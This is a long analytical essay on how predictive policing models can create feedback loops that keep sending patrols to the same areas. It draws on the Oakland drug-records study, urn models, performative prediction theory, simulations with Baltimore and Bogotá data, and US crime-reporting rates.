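Police own most of the data and have officers ready to send, so critics expect any use of forecasts to lead back to patrols. Some evidence supports this. The Kansas City Police Department found that officers sometimes returned to enforcement and supervisors had to remind them to concentrate on prevention. It also found that other city departments were often slow to act. In London, according to Amnesty International UK, police used risk terrain modelling to guide policing in Lambeth and Southwark. Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored possible victims as well as offenders, but R Street reports that people on it were more likely to be arrested and no less likely to be shot.

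Supporters reply that a city can keep the analysis and the money outside the police department. Newark's analysts work at a university, and PSE&G paid for the lights. Rutgers University-Newark's *Newark Public Safety Collaborative Awarded $3 Million Federal Grant* describes federal funding for the partnership's work on places and "non-police centric responses". Residents can also look up the risk maps in an online atlas, according to Newark Public Safety Collaborative's *Newsletter #33*. This reply is convincing for Newark, but few police forces have such a partner, and the partnership still needs crime data.

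If the map is public, an insurer or a house buyer might avoid Alder Street because of its score, even if no officer ever goes there. Risk terrain modelling could make this worse for poor areas, which tend to have more empty buildings. Its supporters can answer that a broken lamp is less of a stigma than a reputation for crime, and that the council can fix it. A council could also publish its list of repairs and keep the scores private. Repairs can also inconvenience people, as they did in Kansas City, where passengers lost a bus stop.

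The most practical objection is that some alternatives to patrols take too long. A forecast for the next 12 hours is no use to a lighting programme that takes three years. Faster services may lack capacity. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, notes that New York's programme for diverting emergency calls missed a substantial share of eligible calls.

Some responses can work within days. In the self-exciting example for Alder Street, the burglary risk was still 70% above its usual level ten days after the break-in, which leaves time for a locksmith to visit the neighbours. Outreach workers can also act quickly, and UCLA Luskin (2026) linked their work with high-risk residents in Newark to less violent crime. Speed hardly matters for repairs to lights and empty buildings because most hot spots are stable, but for the same reason a city could plan those repairs with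 a map that it updates once a year.

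## Why a model can keep sending patrols to the same place

Officers on patrol add records to the data used for the next forecast. The effect of these records may stay small or come to dominate the forecast across the whole map, depending mainly on how much of the data comes from patrols and how the commander divides patrols among areas.

### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known demonstration uses drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, wanted to compare police records with true drug crime. Because nobody can observe true drug crime, they estimated the number of drug users in each square of the map. They did this by combining a 2011 national health survey that asks about drug use with a *synthetic population*, a set of invented residents who match the city's real ones demographically.

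Estimated drug use mostly followed population density, but the drug arrests police recorded in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published self-exciting model on the drug records for each day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. It mostly flagged squares that already had a disproportionate number of records for their estimated drug use. Black residents would have faced these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

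In this result, the software only copied an imbalance already in the data. There was no feedback loop, because the patrols in that run added nothing to the data. To simulate a loop, the researchers did a separate run in which they added 20% to the crimes observed in every flagged square and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The forecasts for flagged squares then exceeded those for other squares by a growing margin.

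The 20% was an assumption, and the estimate of true drug crime is also uncertain. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that a national survey may not fit Oakland perfectly. The survey counts drug users, but police also arrest dealers, who may work on a small number of streets. PredPol's developers say they leave drug offences out. The study is good evidence of what a self-exciting model would do with drug records, but no police force sent the patrols it describes.

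### Two districts and one officer

Ensign and colleagues worked out where such a loop ends by reducing the problem to two districts and one officer, who visits one district a day. In Millgate's case, the model is an urn with a red ball for every recorded incident in the north and a black ball for every one in the south. Each morning the commander draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, she adds another ball of the same colour. A district's chance of a visit therefore equals its share of past records, which is the proportional patrol rule.

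Suppose that the two districts have the same crime rate, so a visit to either one turns up an incident with probability λ. If a share x of the balls are red, the chance of adding a red ball today is xλ, and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x)λ. The expected share of red among new balls is

xλ ÷ (xλ + (1 − x)λ) = x

On average, new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, so nothing pushes the share towards the correct 50%. Early on, chance moves the share up or down. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, and it settles wherever it happens to be.

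The long-run share is a random draw from a *beta distribution*, whose shape depends only on the numbers of red and black balls at the start. Starting with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Starting with 60 red and 40 black, the north's long-run share of patrols will usually be between 50% and 70%. An officer who follows the records never finds out that the districts are identical, although one who chose between them by tossing a coin each morning eventually would.

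Now suppose that a visit turns up an incident 10% of the time in the north and 11% in the south. The expected share of red among new balls becomes

0.10x ÷ (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

If the north has 50% of the balls, it gets 47.6% of the new ones. At 40% it gets 37.7%, and at 10% it gets 9.2%. Its share of the new balls is always a little below its current share, so its current share keeps falling towards zero. In the long run all patrols go to the south, even though it has only 52% of the crime. This is *runaway feedback*, a loop that drives patrol shares away from the shares of true crime.

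This often-quoted example describes the result after unlimited time, and the change can be extremely slow. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and we ignore random variation, the north's share takes more than 180 years of daily visits to fall from 50% to 40%. It would take longer than the age of the universe to reach 10%.

Patrols converge on one area faster when the areas differ more in crime and when old incidents drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two parts of Oakland with the most drug records. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in one area and 2.82 in the other, so the busier area should get 3.69 ÷ 6.51 = 56.7% of patrols. The urn started with one ball for each past incident, 609 for the busier area and 379 for the other, which gave the busier area 61.6% of the balls. To imitate PredPol's limited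 training window, the researchers gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. In simulations covering 1,000 days, patrols converged on the busier area alone.

Ignoring random variation, the busier area receives about 94% of patrols by day 1,000 in this set-up. If the urn keeps every ball, the share is only about 70%, because the 988 old balls dilute the new ones. Ensign and colleagues report that results are similar without forgetting. The end point is the same, but by this calculation patrols take far longer to reach it.

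### Adding victims' reports

Victims report crimes from both districts every day, wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues therefore added reported incidents to the urn. They gave discovered incidents one weight and reported incidents another, with the two adding up to 1, and assumed that both kinds accurately reflect true crime. With a weight of 0.5 each, the expected additions in Oakland are:

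| Officer visits | Balls added for the busier area | Balls added for the quieter area |
|---|---|---|
| Busier area | 0.5 × 3.69 + 0.5 × 3.69 = 3.69 | 0.5 × 2.82 = 1.41 |
| Quieter area | 0.5 × 3.69 = 1.845 | 0.5 × 2.82 + 0.5 × 2.82 = 2.82 |

If the busier area gets a share x of the visits, it gains 1.845 + 1.845x balls on an average day, and the two areas together gain 4.665 + 0.435x. The share stops moving when new balls arrive in the same proportions as the balls already in the urn:

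x = (1.845 + 1.845x) ÷ (4.665 + 0.435x)

This rearranges to 0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.599. The busier area gets 59.9% of patrols where 56.7% would be right, compared with 100% when the urn contains only discovered incidents. (The paper also gives an approximate formula, which would put the figure at 65.4%.)

Reported incidents can also correct a poor initial allocation of patrols. Ensign and colleagues compared the busiest area with a randomly chosen one that had only seven incidents on record but an estimated 2.36 a day. The busiest area starts with 99% of the balls in the urn when it should have 61%. If only discovered incidents count, it ends up with all the patrols. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, its share falls to 65.9%, so in this case the feedback loop removes most of the original error.

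The same equation gives the busier area's share for other mixtures of data. These are the results for the two areas with the most records:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Share of records that come from patrols | Busier area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 0.1 | 5% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 59.9% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 68.3% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 77.6% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96.9% |
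| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At equal weights, patrols produce only a third of the records because the officer can be in just one area at a time. The error is then about three percentage points, and it becomes severe only when patrols produce most of the records.

How much the feedback matters therefore depends on the mix of data. In this model, a forecast built on burglary reports would be fairly safe, as PredPol's developers say, but their critics are right to worry about one built on drug records. The Oakland numbers are estimates of drug use, which hardly anyone reports to the police, so the bottom rows of the table fit them better than the middle row.

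Ensign and colleagues replaced the urn with PredPol's own model, trained on the latest 180 days of data, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct split, even when the data included many reported incidents. This is a serious fault in a tool for allocating police, though it differs from the steady rise to 100% that the urn model predicts. The team also proposed a fix that discards some of the discovered incidents.

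### If patrols deter crime

In the urn model, patrols can discover crimes but not prevent them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect what they predict, distinguishes loops in which past decisions shape the training data from loops in which they change the outcome itself. Real patrols create both kinds of loop, because they affect which crimes are recorded and can also prevent crimes.

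Suppose extra patrols in a Millgate street lead to two more drug records a month and one fewer burglary report. A forecast that uses all offences will send more patrols because the street's total has risen by one, while a forecast that uses only burglaries will send fewer. Whether the feedback loop reinforces or corrects itself therefore depends on which offences the forecast uses.

Hao, Mily and colleagues (2026), in *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, studied a loop with deterrence and no discovered incidents. In their model, burglars drift towards attractive houses, and each burglary makes the houses nearby more attractive for a while. Officers drift towards places with more burglary in the data, but the data arrive late. With π for the density of police and β for the strength of deterrence, a police presence multiplies the local burglary rate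 by

e^(−βπ)

so each additional officer cuts the rate by the same percentage.

When the data arrive promptly, burglary can settle at a steady level. If the delay is long enough, burglary rises and falls in waves, and the hot spots move, split and merge, because officers go to where burglary used to be. Hao and colleagues conclude that timely data do more to stabilise crime than more police. This is nearly the opposite of runaway feedback, because the patrols keep following burglary between districts instead of staying in one.

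The researchers assumed that police deter burglars, so their model can't be evidence of deterrence. There is some evidence from a large urban jurisdiction, where *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found that police presence directed by an algorithm reduced serious property crime. The urn model's assumption of no deterrence therefore looks wrong for burglary and car theft. It is more plausible for drug possession, where a patrol's most visible effect on the data is the arrests it makes.

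### If only the top-ranked areas get patrols

The proportional rule is gentle. Sending officers only to the highest-ranked squares, as PredPol's users did, makes lock-in much faster.

Suppose residents report 10 incidents a month in the north of Millgate and 12 in the south. An officer who spent the whole month in the north would discover five more, and one who spent it in the south would discover six more. Under the proportional rule, the north settles at 44.3% of patrols, close to the correct 45.5%. Now suppose the commander always sends the officer to the district with more records, and the north happens to be ahead when she starts. The north then adds 15 records a month and the south adds 12, so the north stays ahead forever, even though the south has more crime. If the south starts ahead, it adds 18 records a month while the north adds 10, so the south keeps the officer.

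A rule between these extremes can also keep sending patrols to the same place. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews urns in which the chance of adding a red ball can depend on the current share of red balls in almost any way. The share tends to rise when that chance is higher than the share and to fall when it is lower. In one example, customers ask three earlier buyers what they chose and usually go along with the majority.

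The commander in Millgate might draw three past records from the urn each morning and, nine times out of ten, send the officer to the district that appears on at least two of them, and otherwise to the other. If the districts have equal crime and the urn contains only discovered incidents, patrols settle at about 85% in one district and 15% in the other. If she followed the majority less than five times in six, they would settle at an even split. So a fairly small change in how strongly patrols follow the records can decide whether two identical districts are patrolled equally.

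*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) tested the top-ranked rule on a simulated city. Each day, police went to the 50 cells with the highest forecasts from a self-exciting model. The researchers measured how unevenly the predicted hot spots fell across districts, and found that the average gap between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over the simulation.

They also varied the share of incidents that police discovered. The share discovered outside the hot spots explained 69% of the differences between set-ups, while the share discovered inside explained about 5%. The more the police learned about places they weren't patrolling, the less the gap grew, as in the urn. But She and colleagues assumed that police discover 80% to 100% of incidents in and around hot spots, far more than real patrols could. The 21.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to any actual city, though the pattern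 behind it makes sense.

### If crime moves, or there are many districts

The urn model assumes that true crime rates never change. Hao and colleagues mapped Chicago's burglaries for the last two quarters of 2025 and found that the hot spots shifted between them, while the density of officers assigned to each area barely changed. A forecast that uses victims' reports can follow such a shift with some delay, but one that relies on incidents that patrols discover can't follow it once patrols have left a district, because nobody is there to record the new crimes.

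A city also has far more than two districts. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) simulated a grid of 1,600 cells and scattered crimes over it at random, so no cell was really more dangerous than another. Police recorded a basic share of the crimes in every cell, usually 30%, and a larger share wherever a PredPol-type model gave a high forecast.

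By the tenth day, the cells had separated into a group with many records and a group with few. Cells that happened to have a few more crimes than usual got more police attention, which added to their records and kept their forecasts high.

The cells did not separate when the basic share was higher and police added little to it, or when patrols added no records at all. In the second case, the model correctly treated the crimes as background. Chapman and colleagues blame the choice of model, but *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* questions whether the limited number of police was the real cause. Chapman and colleagues' own test without police records suggests that the extra records were essential, whatever the model contributed.

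Some of these simulations averaged ten crimes per cell per day, whereas all 400 squares in the Millgate example together had ten burglaries a week. When Chapman and colleagues used lower, more realistic numbers, based on police data for Hackney, London, the feedback was weaker. The forecasts were also nearly useless, because recorded crime had little connection with true crime. Adding districts does not remove the feedback, but this study probably exaggerates how quickly it would appear in a real city.

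### What a neural network might change

The models described so far are urns, equations or self-exciting formulas. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) used a *generative adversarial network* to place patrols. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One generates crime locations, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Every month, the researchers trained the model on that month's recorded crimes in Baltimore or Chicago and placed 60 simulated officers at the generated locations.

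They compared how often the officers detected crimes that the simulation assigned to Black and white residents. In Baltimore, the average ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. The 2019 figure is so high because the detection rate for white residents was close to zero in most months. Elsewhere in the study, the ratio for Baltimore in 2019 is 0.08 or 0.51 with what appear to be the same settings, so the results are too unstable to show even the direction of the bias. The ratios were steadier when the simulation used reports from citizens.

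The study doesn't test the feedback loop either, because the crimes officers detected did not go into the next month's training data. Barman and Barman leave repeated rounds of feedback to future work. Nobody appears to have published a test of a neural network over many rounds of patrols and retraining, so its likely effects on the loop can only be inferred.

Forecasting models differ in how long old records affect their predictions. PredPol in Los Angeles used the latest 365 days of records. The convolutional LSTM that Albors Zumel and colleagues tested receives at most 14 days of crime history for each forecast, but its weights come from several years of training data, so old records can affect its forecasts for much longer. In the urn model, a longer memory slows the drift towards one district, but it should also slow the recovery from bad data. The records of Millgate's disbanded search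 squad, for example, would drop out of a one-year window within a year but stay in a five-year training set for five years.

The other difference is that a neural network generalises from some squares to others. The self-exciting formula raises a square's forecast because of crimes in or near that square. A network can learn that squares with certain features, such as a liquor store and low incomes, tend to have more recorded crime, and then raise the forecast for every square with those features.

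Suppose ten squares scattered around Millgate have identical features, and patrols in one of them discover 12 drug offences in a year. A model that forecasts only from those features would spread the 12 offences evenly, raising the forecast for each square by 1.2 a year. The patrolled square gets a much smaller increase than its own records would give it, but the other nine now look riskier because of patrols elsewhere. If the commander sends patrols there and they find drugs too, the new records will seem to confirm the forecast when the model is next trained.

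Engineers sometimes want a model to use the links in a graph to fill in missing outcomes from known ones. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a study of city data with biased reporting, describes such methods. They work well when the known outcomes are representative, but if those outcomes come from uneven patrols, the filled-in values would reflect the same unevenness. Wu and Frias-Martinez's network uses data on people's movements between census tracts, so arrests in one tract could affect the forecast for another some distance away. Wu and Frias-Martinez write that crime prediction algorithms reproduce and sometimes worsen the bias in their training data, though the evidence they cite is about forecasts, not repeated patrols.

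Generalisation could also weaken the loop. If residents of the other nine squares report very little crime, those low counts will lower the forecast for the patrolled square too. As in the urn, much depends on what share of the records comes from residents rather than patrols.

### Retraining on what officers happened to see

Computer scientists have a general theory of models that change their own data, which they call *performative prediction*. Suppose engineers put a model in use, collect the data that result, train a new model on them and repeat. A model is *stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about, so that further retraining would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the theory, proved that this procedure reaches a stable model, for suitable loss functions, if

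εβ ÷ γ < 1

ε is how much the data change when the model changes, β is how much a change in the data affects the slope of the loss function, and γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss function curves. Roughly, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data don't change too much in response to the model.

A model can be stable without being good. In the urn model that counts only discovered incidents, sending every patrol to the south is stable in much the same sense, because all the new records then come from the south.

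The proof also assumes that engineers can see what happened in every case. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. A bank, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call such partial outcome data *selective labels*. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that retraining only on the observed cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the stable one that complete data would give.

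Their proof uses a simple example that can be told as a story about loans. Nine in ten applicants are of type A and one in ten is of type B, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has a single adjustable number, θ, between zero and some upper limit. Raising θ makes type B look more likely to repay and type A less likely. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, because any higher value underrates 90% of the applicants. But if the bank starts with θ even slightly above zero, it lends only to type B. All of them repay, so retraining pushes θ to its upper limit, where the model underrates type A as much as it can. The upper limit can be arbitrarily large, and so can the error. This happens even if the applicants don't react to the model.

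When police patrol only the top-ranked squares, a cut-off in the model's scores determines which cases anyone can observe, as it does at this bank. If officers never go to a square, they will not discover any drug offences there.

But victims still phone the police from squares that get no patrols, whereas a bank learns nothing about loans it didn't make. This makes the result much less worrying for burglary. For drug offences, the police may be worse off than the bank, because forecasting software normally treats a square with no records as a square with no crime, while a bank knows that it has no outcome for a rejected applicant.

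The example also depends on a model so crude that favorable evidence about type B automatically counts as unfavorable evidence about type A. A neural network wouldn't necessarily link the two types this way, but it could learn other links that are just as misleading. The researchers' experiments were on lending, so we don't know how large the error would be if a police force retrained its model on the incidents it discovered.

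## What real crime records show about the feedback

In the urn model, patrols badly distort the forecast only when they produce most of the records. In practice, their share varies by offence, because police discover nearly all of the drug possession they record but very few of the burglaries. Patrols can also deter crimes that victims would have reported, which lowers the forecast for the patrolled area.

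### How police learn of a crime

In its National Crime Victimization Survey, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks victims how the police found out. Hart and Rennison (2003), two statisticians at the bureau, combined the answers for violent crimes that police knew about between 1992 and 2000:

| Who told the police | Robbery | Aggravated assault | Simple assault | All violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
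| The victim | 60% | 48% | 54% | 54% |
| Another member of the household | 10% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Someone else, such as a bystander | 17% | 22% | 14% | 16% |
| An official, such as a hospital or school employee | 7% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Nobody, because police were at the scene | 3% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Other | 3% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

For household crimes such as burglary, the police share was 2% in an older round of the survey, and the share reported by household members was 88%. Police shares this small would have little effect in the urn model. The survey answers are more than 25 years old, but the police share has probably not grown since then, because mobile phones have made it easier for bystanders to call.

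The survey has no such figure for drug possession, but almost every record of it starts with an officer. Some records of public-order offences start with neighbours phoning about drunken fights or open drug dealing, and others start with officers acting on what they see.

A forecast for all offences together mixes these very different records. If Millgate records 40 burglaries and ten cases of possession in a month, patrols probably found one of the burglaries and all ten possession cases. Patrols therefore produced about a fifth of the records, mostly where officers were searching people. If the forecast excluded possession, patrols would have produced one in 40 of its records.

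Real patrols may also discover much less crime than the simulations assume. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot spot patrols led to four arrests, though the patrols may have discovered more incidents than that. Pittsburgh is also a rare case of a neural network directing real patrols. A small network forecast temporary flare-ups, while a moving average of past crime counts identified long-lasting hot spots. The moving average alone captured more crime than the other models the researchers compared, including self-exciting ones.

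A few extra records may not change a forecast much. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* describes a test in which Jeffrey Brantingham, PredPol's co-founder, added crimes to a real data set or removed them, in steps from 2% to 20%. Additions had to reach 10% before they moved the self-exciting model's fitted numbers by more than one standard deviation. Removals had to be substantial too. Brantingham had a financial interest in the result. Also, a small change in the fitted numbers can still move a square into or out of the top ten.

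### What happens to the records when patrols increase

Patrols discover and deter crimes, and they can also make residents more or less willing to report them. Only data from real patrols can show whether these effects together raise or lower the number of recorded crimes.

Jabri used a change in one police department's forecast settings as something close to an experiment. The department serves more than a million people and used PredPol, which flagged 24 boxes in each district for each shift. Officers had instructions to visit these boxes between calls. On 20 November 2019, the department added burglaries of homes and businesses to the offences used in its day-shift forecast. Officers then received boxes based on the new settings, but the software kept calculating boxes under the old settings in the background. Jabri compared the boxes calculated under the old settings before the change,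 when officers received them, with those calculated under the same settings afterwards, when officers did not. The comparison adjusted for each box's usual level of crime and its recent crimes.

These are the results for every 1,000 times the software flagged a box. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Type of record | Average in flagged boxes | Change when officers received the box | Range |
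|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to −0.01 |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.49 | +0.58 | +0.07 to +1.09 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.78 | −0.06 to +1.62 |

Recorded serious crime fell by about 30%, while records of gunshot calls and traffic incidents rose. The patrols removed about twice as many records as they added, so even a forecast that used all three kinds would have sent fewer patrols to these boxes afterwards. The actual forecast used gunshot calls but not traffic incidents, which lowered its predictions for these boxes further.

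None of these estimates is precise. The true fall in serious crime could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. The estimated rise in gunshot calls is bigger than the average number of these calls, so its size is hardly reliable. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went. But the pattern makes sense, because victims report most of the serious crimes and officers find most of the traffic offences.

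The study's results also imply that either kind of feedback builds up slowly. If the software gave officers the same box on every day shift for a year, that box would have about one fewer serious crime on record, out of three or four. But of the 1,924 boxes flagged on at least one day shift between May 2019 and March 2020, 48% were flagged on fewer than six shifts and 83% on 30 or fewer. Thirty shifts would remove only about a tenth of one crime from a box's record. Only about 120 boxes were flagged on more than 100 shifts, and those are where patrols could noticeably change the next forecast.

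Jabri gives no estimate for drug offences but cites the closest evidence, a 2020 study of police numbers by Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues. They found that larger forces recorded more low-level offences, such as drug possession and disorderly conduct, and that serious crime fell. The study compared whole forces, so it can't show what one more patrol in Alder Street would do, but the contrast between offences is the same.

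### How much discovery it takes to outweigh deterrence

A little algebra shows when patrols will raise the number of records. Suppose a street would have c crimes without patrols. The public reports a share r of them, patrols deter a share δ, and officers discover a share q of the crimes that nobody reports. Then

records without patrols = rc

records with patrols = (1 − δ)c × (r + (1 − r)q)

Patrols raise the count only if

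q > δr ÷ ((1 − δ)(1 − r))

Suppose patrols deter a fifth of all offences. City residents in the United States reported about 42% of burglaries and trespasses to police between 2020 and 2023 (Wang and Thompson, 2025, *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*). At that rate, officers would have to discover more than 18% of unreported burglaries before recorded burglaries rose, which is hard to imagine. If people report only 1% of drug possession, officers need to discover only one unreported case in 400, which a few searches could do.

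For burglary, then, patrols should deter far more crime than they add to the records. But Akpinar and colleagues point out that a force could withdraw patrols from a neighbourhood precisely because they were working. The burglars may then come back, and the forecast will rise only after more people have been burgled.

Fewer reports don't always mean fewer crimes, though. If residents who used to report 42% of burglaries now report 34%, recorded burglaries fall by 19% even if the actual number hasn't changed. Akpinar and colleagues cite research that suggests this could happen, which found that people whom police had stopped or otherwise approached were less likely to report a later crime, and that the effect was stronger among African Americans and poorer people. Jabri used only police data and so can't rule this out. Years of stops in the same streets might change whether people report crimes,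 but one visit by a patrol car seems unlikely to do so that same day.

*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates crime policy in Bolivia, counts crimes and reports separately because reports can rise when crime does not. If a reform makes people in the simulation trust the police more, they may report more crimes even though the number of victims stays the same. A forecast trained on those reports would wrongly show crime increasing, and the error would be largest for the reforms that raised trust the most.

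### A simulation with Baltimore's crime records

The *Comparative Simulation Study*, by Samin Semsar, Gabriella Waters and colleagues, uses published crime records from Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018, to simulate the feedback loop under conditions closer to real ones. It tests whether a self-exciting model creates more bias than the ordinary hot spot maps it replaces, a comparison earlier simulations had not made.

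Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's published formula with two kernel density maps, one using a month of crime history and the other a year or more. Each method started with real crimes from before 1 January 2019 and then placed officers in the city's neighbourhoods every day for 300 days.

Each day's real crimes then took place in the simulation, and officers detected some of them. If a neighbourhood had k officers, the chance that they detected a given crime there was

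P(detected) = 1 − (1 − 0.5)^k

The chance of detecting a crime was zero with no officers, 50% with one and 75% with two. Detected crimes went into the data for the next day's patrols, along with any crimes that victims reported.

The researchers tested every combination of 40 or 400 officers, reports of 40% of crimes or none, and records of all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each of the eight settings 20 times and averaged the results.

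PredPol did best overall. Police detected the largest share of crimes with PredPol in seven of the eight settings, and the smallest with the one-month map in six. PredPol also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their average share of police in five settings. When the researchers compared each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime, the racial gap was smallest with PredPol in six settings and largest with the one-year map in seven.

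But PredPol's results also got worse more often as the days passed. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each measure worsened over the 300 days:

| Measure | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in average share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

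On the final day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. PredPol and the one-year map used the same records, but PredPol gives recent ones more weight, so crimes that officers have just detected affect its forecasts sooner. In the map, the old records dilute the new ones. A force that keeps its software for several years might therefore do better with the cruder one-year map, although 300 days is too short to be sure.

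PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults, but in most settings they drifted towards white neighbourhoods when it included all crimes. With all crimes included, the neighbourhoods that most often got more than their share of police were mostly white, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, although they also included two Black neighbourhoods, Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill. Patrols probably drifted towards white neighbourhoods because the full records include a lot of theft, which happens where there are shops and visitors.

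Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations, but the drift narrowed the gap. Semsar and colleagues warn that such a gap could close and then open in the other direction if the simulation ran for longer. Their result shows that the choice of offences can reverse the drift, so the Oakland findings about drug records don't automatically apply to a forecast of all crime.

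The detection formula makes the feedback far too strong. Where victims report 40% of crimes, one officer raises the chance that a crime enters the data from 40% to 70%, so more than four in ten of the crimes recorded in that neighbourhood are in the data only because of the officer. In the national survey, police at the scene accounted for 6% of known violent crime. The four settings without victims' reports are even less realistic, at least for assault and burglary. The comparison between methods may still hold, because all three used the same formula, but we can learn little about the real city from the speed of the drift.

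The simulation also treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of the crimes that occurred. If police had recorded too many offences in Sandtown-Winchester before 2019, extra patrols there would appear justified in the simulation. It assumes that every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate and that patrols deter no one. All three methods are simple formulas, so the study does not show how a neural network would behave.

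### How victims' reports can mislead without any patrols

A forecast that uses only victims' reports avoids most of the feedback, but it still depends on who reports. When the share of crimes that victims report differs between areas or groups, researchers call this *differential reporting*. Akpinar and colleagues isolated its effect by simulating a city where patrols neither discover nor deter crimes.

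They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 districts, which gives figures for much smaller areas than most national surveys do. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported it. The city has also tried forecasts of this kind. In *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018) describe a self-exciting model that they built and deployed there.

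The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and its share of victims. They then deleted crimes at random until the share remaining in each district matched its reporting rate. One self-exciting model, similar to PredPol's, learned from all the crimes, and another learned only from the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model chose 50 one-kilometre grid squares as hot spots, about 5.7% of the city. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times.

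The model with all the crimes chose about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model with only reported crimes did not:

| District | Residents who were victims in six months | Victims who reported | Lowest true crime rate that made a square a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

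The last column gives expected crimes per square per day in a simulation with the population scaled down to a fortieth of its real size. With complete data, the figure was around 0.5 in districts that regularly had hot spots. With only reported crimes, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get a patrol.

Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate. It got only 20% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy got 126%. Kennedy had 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén (about 141,000 to 90,000) but 3.4 times as many reports (about 40,000 to 12,000), which explains the difference.

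A simple moving average made much the same mistakes as the self-exciting model, so the errors come from the data. A neural network trained on the same reports would probably make them too, because the reports don't show where crimes went unreported. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate made the number of hot spots per district more accurate, but the model still often picked the wrong squares within the district.

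The errors did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén, which lost most of its hot spots, is one of the wealthiest parts of the city. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a low reporting rate, at 17%. The districts that got too many hot spots ranged from working class to middle class.

The crimes in this study are artificial, and the survey asked people where they lived, not where the crime took place. A Kennedy resident may well have had a phone stolen in Usaquén. Bogotá's reporting rates are also lower than American ones. But the basic mechanism requires only that reporting rates differ between areas, so it can occur even if no officer is prejudiced. In their *FairSense* simulation, She and colleagues adapted the artificial crimes from this study and added patrols.

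### How much reporting differs in the United States

American figures suggest that the size of the problem depends on the offence. Wang and Thompson give the share of crimes that victims reported between 2020 and 2023:

| Offence | Urban residents | Suburban residents | Rural residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and trespassing | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Car theft | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Other theft | 20% | 28% | 31% |
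| Robbery | 63% | 49% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Simple assault | 32% | 39% | 46% |

The reporting gap between city and suburbs is almost zero for burglary, which helps the forecasts that PredPol's defenders have in mind. For other theft, the same number of crimes would produce about 37% more reports in the suburbs than in the city, while for robbery it would produce more in the city. These are averages over huge areas, so two neighbourhoods in one city could differ as much as Kennedy and Usaquén, and the difference would not appear in the national figures.

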